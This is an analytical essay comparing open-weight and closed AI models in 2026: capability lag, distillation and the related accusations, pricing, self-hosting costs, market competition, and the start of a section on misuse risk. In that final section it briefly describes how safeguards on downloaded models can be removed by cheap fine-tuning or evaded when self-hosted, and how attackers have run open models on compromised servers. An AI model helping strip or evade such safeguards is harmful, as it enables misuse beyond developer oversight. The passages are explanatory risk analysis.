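Suppose a frontier developer finishes a model on 1 January, tests it for three months and releases it on 1 April. An open developer finishes an equally good model on 1 June and publishes the weights on 15 June. The published lag is two and a half months, but the open developer reached that level of ability five months after its rival. To find the technical lag, one has to add the time the closed model waited and subtract the time the open model waited:

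technical lag = published lag + closed model's wait − open model's wait

Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai can use those months to keep improving its scores. Lambert considers this the main reason Chinese developers appear to keep up. This is an informed guess, because the companies don't usually publish when they finish a model. If a frontier developer waits three months to release a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on release was closer to five months than to two.

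Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an unusual case because the public knew about it, so outsiders could include it in some comparisons. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software against attacks. It scored 80 on PortBench, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public the same month, scored 78. Leaving Mythos Preview out would therefore make little difference to the lag on that test. Its lead was larger on a test of writing working attacks against a web browser's software, where it scored 57 to GPT-5.5's 41.

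A company choosing a model can ignore unreleased ones because it can't buy them. But estimating how far ahead the frontier developers are in research also requires counting the months their models were held before release, and for most models nobody outside the company knows that number.

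## Can open developers keep pace?

Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, even though most of their developers have far less money and computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with about a tenth of a frontier developer's computing power probably can't make up the whole difference through greater efficiency. They may still follow a few months behind, because copying an advance takes less work than making it.

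### What helps followers

Once one company shows that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵.

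The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability also falls every year as methods and data improve, but estimates of the rate vary widely. An older study found that the computing needed for pretraining fell threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for more recent models, counting post-training. A reader of the LessWrong version objects that this result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a big improvement. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, less than twice what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

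Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral. But higher pay draws people toward closed companies. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Open developers can use each other's tools and models. Prime Intellect runs a hub where developers share environments for reinforcement learning, which are tasks with automatic checks. A model attempts the tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. The American start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself but began post-training with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's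 models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

### What helps leaders

Followers still have to run many experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more computing power on them than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy a finished recipe. Some methods also save more computing at larger scales, which favours companies with more chips. Epoch AI points out that scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern design of language models all came from Google and OpenAI. A shortage of chips may still push a company towards riskier and more original ideas. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on release day might need three months to train its own.

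Data is harder to copy than methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about a millionth as much computing as V4-Pro's pretraining, so they would have missed methods that help only at scale. Still, if data matters this much, a leader's private data is an advantage that published papers don't remove.

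American companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a newsletter article based partly on visits to Chinese developers, found no comparable industry in China. One Chinese team tried local suppliers but gave up because the quality was poor.

Frontier developers can also keep a strong model private and use it to write training data for the next one. They rarely reveal much about their progress. When OpenAI published measurements of its base models in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

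AI that speeds up its owner's research could eventually matter more than any of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success rate on one test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds fast progress in the skills AI research requires. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

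AI may have sped up AI development only modestly so far. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on ideas, data and chips for experiments. Followers can use many of the same tools, so the leader gains a lasting advantage mainly when it keeps its best model to itself or can afford to run many more copies.

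### What distillation transfers

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders can collect only the teacher's text and train the student to predict it, much as in pretraining.

Worked reasoning is much more useful than answers alone for training a model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on school arithmetic problems. The model got 0.76% right before training and 3.43% after training on questions and final answers. After training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it got 52% to 55%. Part of this gain probably came just from learning to set out an answer. On harder mathematics, the model got only 12% to 16% after training on worked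 solutions, compared with 11% after training on answers alone.

A student model also needs to be large enough. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter student 72.6%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%.

Distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts and the developer has to pay for the computing needed to generate them. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that answers copied from another model are most useful for getting a model started in a new subject. A developer might collect answers to about a million prompts, then spend a long time on filtering and reinforcement learning. The strongest model often isn't the best one to copy from. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because more of a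 model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning.

With further training, a model distilled from another (a "student") can surpass the model it learned from (its "teacher"). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert attributes much of that lead to distillation from Opus. This contradicts Interconnected's claim that a student can never be better than its teacher.

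### The accusations

After R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What they were for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
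| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of Olmo 3. Lambert considered DeepSeek's total negligible, which may be slightly overstated, since the same assumptions give 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model.

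In April, a White House memo argued that abilities gained through distillation might not last as companies got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

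CyberScoop reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The token count doesn't establish that distillation was the core. Billions of tokens could matter a lot in post-training, but developers pretrain large models on tens of trillions. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a distillation campaign adds.

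There is public evidence that Chinese researchers use American models in this way. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and produced 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Government documents encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to distil American models.

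The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied wrongdoing, according to TechRadar. When American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

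A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in what they claim, but the second explanation fits better with how much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning.

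CISA's acting director has urged American developers to protect their platforms, according to MeriTalk. They can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning or offering their best models only to selected customers. But *The Distillation Game* found that even summaries of a model's reasoning help a student model, and Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their models. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese developers much.

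### What if distillation stopped?

DeepSeek has already shown that a developer can train a reasoning model without copying another model's reasoning. It made one version of R1 from a base model using only reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, concedes that this method was less efficient and gave slightly odd results, but argues that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

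The timing of recent releases also suggests that open developers don't need to train on outputs from the best closed model to keep pace. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, which Lambert says was probably too late for Moonshot to use it for Kimi K3 or for Z.ai to use it for GLM-5.2. Both companies could still have trained on outputs from earlier Claude models.

The House Homeland Security Committee cites a frontier developer's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Z.ai presumably couldn't collect large amounts of text from Mythos Preview to train GLM-5.3, although it may have used other American models released in the meantime.

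A rough calculation gives an idea of how much time a follower might lose. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several times over. Suppose the saving is threefold, while ordinary progress reduces the computing needed sixfold a year. A developer that lost the saving and couldn't get more chips would have to wait for ordinary progress to replace it:

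extra delay = log 3 ÷ log 6 = 0.61 years, or about seven months

The delay would be a full year with ordinary progress of threefold a year, and about three months with 60-fold progress. These figures are probably too high, because the developer could also learn from other open models or hire experts to write data.

The delay would happen once and not keep growing. Interconnected likewise predicts a "temporary setback", mainly for independent developers such as Moonshot, because Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses. The September advisory also names Alibaba, which weakens this distinction.

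### The same lag can mean a bigger gap

Suppose the ability of the best closed model rises by *g* points a year on some index, and open developers copy each advance after a fixed delay of *d* years. Then

closed score at time *t* = *F* + *g* × *t*

open score at time *t* = *F* + *g* × (*t* − *d*)

gap = *g* × *d*

The lag is always *d*, however fast the frontier moves, but the gap in ability is proportional to *g*. This table uses a delay of four months:

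| Speed of the frontier | Points per year | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 2.0 |
| Best models since September 2024 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 29 | 9.7 |

The first two rates come from Epoch AI. The third is a trend from a METR graph that dprkay (2026) discusses in *dprkay's Shortform*. It uses a related index that may not be exactly comparable. Lorica gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, so a gap of 9.7 points would be nearly half the difference between the two models.

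When progress at the frontier speeds up, followers continue at the old pace for another four months because they are still copying models from before the change. The capability gap widens during those months and then levels off. The lag stays at four months throughout, so measuring it alone would not reveal the wider gap.

### Did the frontier speed up in 2026?

OpenAI's November figures seem to show that progress in pretraining sped up sharply. They give the log-perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of 13 base models on text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If open models lagged closed ones by four months, the gap on this measure would have grown from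 0.007 to 0.052 by June. Outsiders can't check whether open models then sped up as well, because the test text is private.

But better prediction doesn't translate directly into ability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, and most of the difference in their scores came from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan notes does not affect pretraining loss. METR has pointed out that two broad indexes of ability show no such break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the gap in ability is now seven times as large.

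Whether open developers can keep pace depends partly on what caused the acceleration. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration is temporary, and followers should catch up after their usual delay. If AI is instead doing more and more of the research, *g* could keep rising, and the gap would keep growing even with a constant lag.

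The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may have had a one-time speed-up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, open developers could expect a similar speed-up, and some may already have had it.

### Three forecasts for 2027

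Cloutier and colleagues make the best argument for convergence. They think no method stays secret for long. Catch-up times halved with each new era they studied, and if the current three-month lag also halved, it would be about six weeks by the end of 2027. But a new era beginning in 2027 would put the leaders further ahead at first.

Epoch AI argues for a steady lag. It thinks Chinese and open developers have kept pace because their share of computing power hasn't changed much, and in April it expected the gap between the US and China to narrow little for two or three years. A three-month lag at the end of 2027 would mean a gap of 3.5 points if the frontier advances 14 points a year, or about 7 points if it advances 29.

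Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and in November the US government announced further restrictions on chip sales to China. Epoch AI also expects AI-assisted research to favour companies with more computing power over the next few years. If closed models advanced by 29 points a year and open models by 14, the lag would grow by about half a month every month, from three months at the start of 2027 to about nine months by the end of that year.

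Open models seem most likely to stay about as far behind closed ones as they are now. Open developers can still copy closed ones, and the better-funded can afford much larger training runs than they have made so far, if they can get the chips. If the gap changes, it is more likely to widen than to close, because leading developers can withhold both their best models and the research those models produce. The clearest early sign of a widening gap would be open models improving more slowly in 2027 than closed models did a few months earlier.

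### Who pays for the next model?

Matching an old model gets cheaper every year, but staying four months behind the leader may not. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a sixth each year, a follower that matches the leader's model four months later needs about 55% as much computing as the leader used, and one that waits a year needs about 17%. A developer short of money can therefore save a great deal by falling further behind, though these figures cover only the final training run.

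Falling prices make this more likely, because Z.ai and MiniMax already rely on shareholders to pay for most of their research. If those shareholders stop funding it, the most likely remaining sponsors are governments and companies that profit from chips, cloud services or advertising.

Start-ups could also keep their best models closed. Epoch AI notes that companies change their minds in both directions: Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed. The measured lag depends on these decisions as well as on technical progress. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, the lag on Raschka's measure in early December could have been as long as six months instead of three, with no difference in Moonshot's technology.

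## What do open models do to competition?

An open model can hold down the price of a closed one even if it is less capable. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can do most of a customer's work for less, the customer will pay extra for Claude only where its greater ability is worth the money. Open models also let companies change suppliers or run a model themselves, although many still find closed models easier to use.

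### How a downloadable model limits prices

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model if the licence allows. A host that charges far more than its costs can expect another to undercut it, so the price should fall towards the cost of running the model. Hosts can enter the market quickly. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-tracking site ModelIndex, lists seven companies selling Ergo two days after its release. Five of Amazon's six competitors charged Amazon's basic price and the sixth charged 10% less. Amazon's price may already have been close to cost, or the others may have copied it.

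Hosts had more time to compete over Kimi K3. In early October, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 offers, with prices for new input starting at $0.65 per million tokens, while Moonshot charged about $3. But the cheap offers had drawbacks. One host took 58 seconds to start answering and then produced seven tokens a second.

Licences also limit this competition. The terms on Ergo and K3 mean a large cloud company can't just download either model and undercut its maker.

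Having several sellers doesn't create much price competition when one company controls a closed model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell Claude Fable 5.2, and *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same standard price for all four.

How much more a customer should pay for a better closed model depends on what failures cost:

highest worthwhile closed price = open price + (difference in success rates × cost of a failure)

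On Amazon's own software tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 85.3% of the time and Ergo 65.4%, a difference of 19.9 percentage points. Ergo cost $1.41 per task. If each failure wastes $30 of a programmer's time, Opus is worth up to $7.38 per task ($1.41 + 0.199 × $30). If each failure wastes only $2, Opus is worth up to $1.81.

Open models therefore limit what closed developers can charge most for easy work, where open and closed models have similar success rates, and for work where mistakes do little harm. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less than frontier models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

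### One month's bill

Suppose a small software company uses AI agents to write code. In a month the agents send a model a billion tokens and get 10 million back. Most of the input is text they have sent before, such as the company's existing code. Providers store the results of processing this text in a cache and charge much less when the agents send it again. Of the billion input tokens, 980 million are cached and 20 million are new.

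The proportions in this example are realistic. In tests for Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model's output came to about 1% of its input. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) priced ten days of coding sessions and found that cached input made up 67% of the cost with the earlier Fable 5. At the same prices, cached input would make up 58% of the cost in this example.

The Kimi prices are Moonshot's own from October (*Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), and the Ergo prices are Amazon's from December.

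| Monthly use | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 million cached input tokens | $196 | $196 | $29 |
| 20 million new input tokens | $160 | $40 | $20 |
| 10 million output tokens | $400 | $100 | $30 |
| Total | $756 | $336 | $79 |

Fable's listed prices for new input and output are four times Kimi's, but the bill is only 2.25 times as high because both companies charge $0.20 per million cached tokens. Without caching, the same work would cost $8,400 on Fable and $2,100 on Kimi. The table leaves out Anthropic's extra charge for putting text into the cache, which would make Fable somewhat more expensive.

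The table also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. In Amazon's test of software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi $1.58, so Ergo was about 10% cheaper. Yet Kimi's list prices are two to seven times Ergo's, depending on the type of token. If Amazon used list prices, Ergo must have used roughly two to six times as many tokens as Kimi. At the ratio Amazon found, work that costs $336 on Kimi would cost about $300 on Ergo, not $79.

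Ergo also succeeded more often on this test. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi. Amazon chose the tasks, so other customers may not see the same saving.

Published costs per task are hard to compare across tests. Artificial Analysis reports $26.54 for Fable 5.2 and, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, $2.11 for Kimi. The figures come from different versions of its index, which use different tests, so they don't show that Fable costs twelve times as much as Kimi for the same work.

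Some closed models are no more expensive than Kimi. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the same input and output prices as Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company can therefore save money by switching to a cheaper closed model, without having to choose a host or check an open licence.

### Running the model yourself

A company that downloads Ergo pays nothing for the weights but needs hardware to run them. Its 1.1 trillion parameters take up 550 gigabytes at four bits each. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves little room for the text the model is working on, so two servers are a safer assumption. Renting those sixteen chips around the clock costs about $23,400 a month at $2 per chip-hour, the price used in DeepSeek's and Ai2's cost estimates.

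The company also needs people to install updates, watch for faults and keep the servers secure. One engineer at a hypothetical $180,000 a year adds $15,000 a month, bringing the monthly total to about $38,400. One person can't be on call day and night, so a service that customers rely on would need more staff.

Self-hosting would not save money for the small software company in the example. Its own servers would cost about 480 times as much as buying Ergo from Amazon, so it would need about 480 times as much work to break even, and the servers would have to be able to handle it. Compared with Fable, it would break even at about 50 times as much work, if both models used the same number of tokens. Self-hosting can therefore cost less than an expensive closed model but still cost more than buying the open model from a host.

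Kimi would need even more hardware, because its 1.56 terabytes won't fit on sixteen H100s. Three eight-chip servers would cost about $35,000 a month, not counting staff. But one H100, at about $1,460 a month, can run many of the small Qwen models that people download most.

Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, also finds that running Ergo privately costs more, and says businesses accept this to keep their data in house. For a bank or hospital, the extra cost may be worth it. Self-hosting also limits what hosts can charge very large customers, who could buy or rent their own chips instead.

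### Why developers hold back

In the Mozilla and SlashData survey, more developers used open models than closed ones, but open models reached production less often. This may be partly because open models are free to download, so developers can try several and abandon most. A company that pays for a closed model may already have a product in mind.

The survey's other answers suggest that operating the models is also an obstacle. Besides the cost of hardware and worries about security, 24% of respondents named maintenance and updates, 23% the difficulty of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Security concerns ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia. Former users of open models complained of cost about as often as current users, but mentioned operational problems more often.

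Mozilla also compared companies of different sizes, using answers from 954 professional developers. Larger companies were more successful than smaller ones at getting closed models into production, but not at getting open models into production. Mozilla takes this as evidence that better tools would help more than bigger budgets. Closed services tend to come with security certification and support for American medical-privacy rules, which a company running its own model has to arrange itself.

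In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used OpenRouter data to estimate how much money customers lose by staying with closed models. They found cases where customers paid for a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. Switching to the open models in those cases would have reduced average prices by more than 70%. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated savings of about $25 billion for 2025.

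The $25 billion estimate depends on several doubtful assumptions. One is that test scores are a good measure of what customers need, but Kimi beats Opus 5.5 on one public programming test and does much worse on Amazon's private tasks. Customers who stay with Opus may know this from experience. Another is that OpenRouter's users resemble everyone else. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. Some of the $25 billion was probably a reasonable price for reliability and convenience, but it is believable that many customers could pay less. Some customers have since made part of that saving, as open models have taken a growing share of use on several services.

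### Three American companies

The House committees' investigation gives more detail about companies that adopted open models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation.

One of Airbnb's customised Qwen models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company with this much routine work has good reason to prefer a cheap model that it can train on its own records.

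DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 in computing, though this count doesn't measure how important each one was. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said in July that a Moonshot model was "better quality" and cheaper (Fortune, 2026).

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

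Anysphere trained Composer 2, a model it offers in its Cursor coding tool, from an open base model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Starting from Moonshot's weights saved Anysphere the cost of pretraining and let it compete with the companies whose closed models it also sells. Customers learned about the Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models had no easy way to know they were using one.

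Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Spending figures and revenue-based estimates of market share therefore miss much of this use.

### Are models becoming a commodity?

In a commodity business, customers see little difference between sellers and choose the cheapest, so profit margins are low. Some AI abilities are already close to being commodities. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model comparable to GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Cheaper computing and better methods explain some of the fall, but competition made sellers pass those savings on.

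Prices at the frontier are falling too. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it cut the standard price by 20%, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Cached input had already become much cheaper in September. The month of coding in the example would have cost $1,680 on Fable 5 in June, more than twice its cost at November prices. Open models may have contributed to these cuts, but Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, whose cheaper closed models are often easier for its customers to adopt.

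Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still twelve times what it had been a year earlier, which is strong evidence that customers in 2026 didn't see frontier models as interchangeable with free ones. The growth is weaker evidence about margins, because revenue can grow while each sale becomes less profitable, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.

Open developers charge different prices. In Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) ("Kimi's Biggest Problem Is That It Wants Everything, but Its Chips Are Limited"), a million input and a million output tokens cost $12 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the latest Flash models from DeepSeek and MiniMax cost $0.75 outside busy hours. Customers kept paying Moonshot's higher prices. Huxiu cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, before K3.1 Pro came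 out.

One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. If each of those remaining queries cost 50 times as much, which is Krikorian's upper figure, they would still account for 72% of what companies spend on queries. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep producing models that are clearly better at difficult work, because older abilities become cheap within a year or two.

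Open models are more likely to make model-building unprofitable for companies whose closed models are behind the frontier than for the leaders. Those companies' customers can switch to Claude or GPT for difficult work, or to an open model for everything else.

### Do open models spread market power?

A start-up can use an open model to compete without spending years on pretraining, as Anysphere did. Small inference providers can also sell the same model as Amazon. There are more American models to choose from, too. In *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, Fried (2026) lists open-weight models from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection.

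Downloads and derivatives are concentrated in Alibaba's Qwen models, but this gives Alibaba less power than a similar share of sales would. Airbnb, for example, pays Alibaba nothing, and Alibaba can't raise the price of a model Airbnb already has. Alibaba still influences which tools other developers build and which model they try next. This influence would matter more if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, because developers would have to choose between paying Alibaba and moving their work to another family of models.

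Companies that own chips and data centres have more direct power, because every copy of a model needs hardware to run on. Amazon earns money whichever model its cloud customers run, and it plans to offer its fastest chips for other developers' models, according to Fried. Open weights make it easier to switch cloud companies, but most customers who switch will still rent from a large one or use Nvidia's chips.

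The services that direct customers to models could also become concentrated. Mozilla notes that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy one of them, OpenRouter. Hosts depend on OpenRouter for customers, so Stripe could gain influence over which hosts get business, although developers can also go to a host directly.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that Chinese open models will reduce competition because China is using state policy and capital to kill it (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Economists call this strategy predatory pricing. A company sells at a loss until its rivals leave, then raises prices to recover the money. This is difficult with open weights because anyone can still host the old models cheaply after the rivals have gone. A developer could raise prices only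 on new models that were clearly better or came with restrictive licences.

Cheap Chinese models could still discourage American companies from training alternatives. According to the House report, the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models. But Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report, and Meta and Reflection had released large models in October. So far, Chinese competition seems to have brought more American companies into open models than it has driven out, though several of them can pay for the work with money from their other businesses.

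### Can open weights prevent dependence on a supplier?

A company with a copy of a model's weights can keep using that model even if the developer raises its prices. When DeepSeek raised prices in August, output on its own service became 2.3 to 4.6 times as expensive, according to Mozilla. Customers of that service had to pay more or leave, but a company running DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers could continue at the same cost.

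The House Homeland Security Committee bases its warning about dependence partly on how hard it is to trace derivative models. Anysphere's case supports that point, because its customers couldn't plan for a problem with Moonshot's model if they didn't know they were using it.

DoorDash's six-month delay is weaker evidence because it comes from connecting a model to a larger system, adjusting the software around it and testing the result. Replacing a closed American model in the same system might take just as long, and DoorDash would have less control over the timing if the developer withdrew the model. With downloaded weights, DoorDash can keep its old model running until the replacement is ready.

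Nobody can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded, but the developer can still refuse to publish the next version or attach stricter terms to it. The company's model then falls further behind every month. At the rate Mozilla measured, the length of task that the best closed model can complete more than quadruples in a year. Falling behind matters little for summarising support calls, but a coding tool that kept the same model for a year would probably lose customers.

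A company can also become dependent on a host, for example if it chose Ergo for its speed on Amazon's chips. Someone who uses Kimi only through Moonshot's own service depends on Moonshot in the same way that a customer of a closed model depends on its developer, except that other hosts may be available in an emergency.

The most useful precaution for companies that want to limit their dependence on one model is to test a second one regularly on their own work. A spare copy of the weights helps only if the company also has the chips, staff and software to run it, or a contract with a host that does.

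## Do open weights make AI more dangerous?

A criminal can misuse an open-weight model more easily than a closed model of the same ability, because nobody can watch what the criminal does with it or take it away. But publishing a particular model may not make the world more dangerous, since criminals may already have something just as good and defenders can download the model too. The best evidence in late 2026 concerns cyberattacks. Open models can now write attack code that hardly any model could write a year ago, but nobody has publicly shown that a serious attack happened because a model's weights were available.

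### What changes on release

A developer that runs its model as a service can close an account, add a filter or switch the model off. In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and told the authorities. Monitoring limited the harm, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

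Moonshot AI couldn't do the same to someone running Kimi K3 on rented chips, because it wouldn't know about the attack and has no way to disable the copy. The same problem arises when researchers find a dangerous weakness in a model. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, which an attacker has no reason to do.

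Safeguards are also weaker after release. The developer's own filters don't apply to a downloaded copy, and training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less computing power than creating the model did. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was possibly harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists tricks.

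Someone can still control many users' access to large open models. Most people can't run K3 themselves, so they use an inference provider, which can keep records and ban customers just as Anthropic can. An attacker who wants to avoid this needs expensive servers or access to someone else's. Japan's AI Safety Institute refers to reports of attackers who installed open models on cloud computers they had broken into.

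### How to judge marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess these dangers in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that it isn't enough to show that someone could do harm with an open model, because the person might have managed equally well with a search engine or a closed model. Their framework comes down to six questions:

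1. Who might do what harm with the model, and how?
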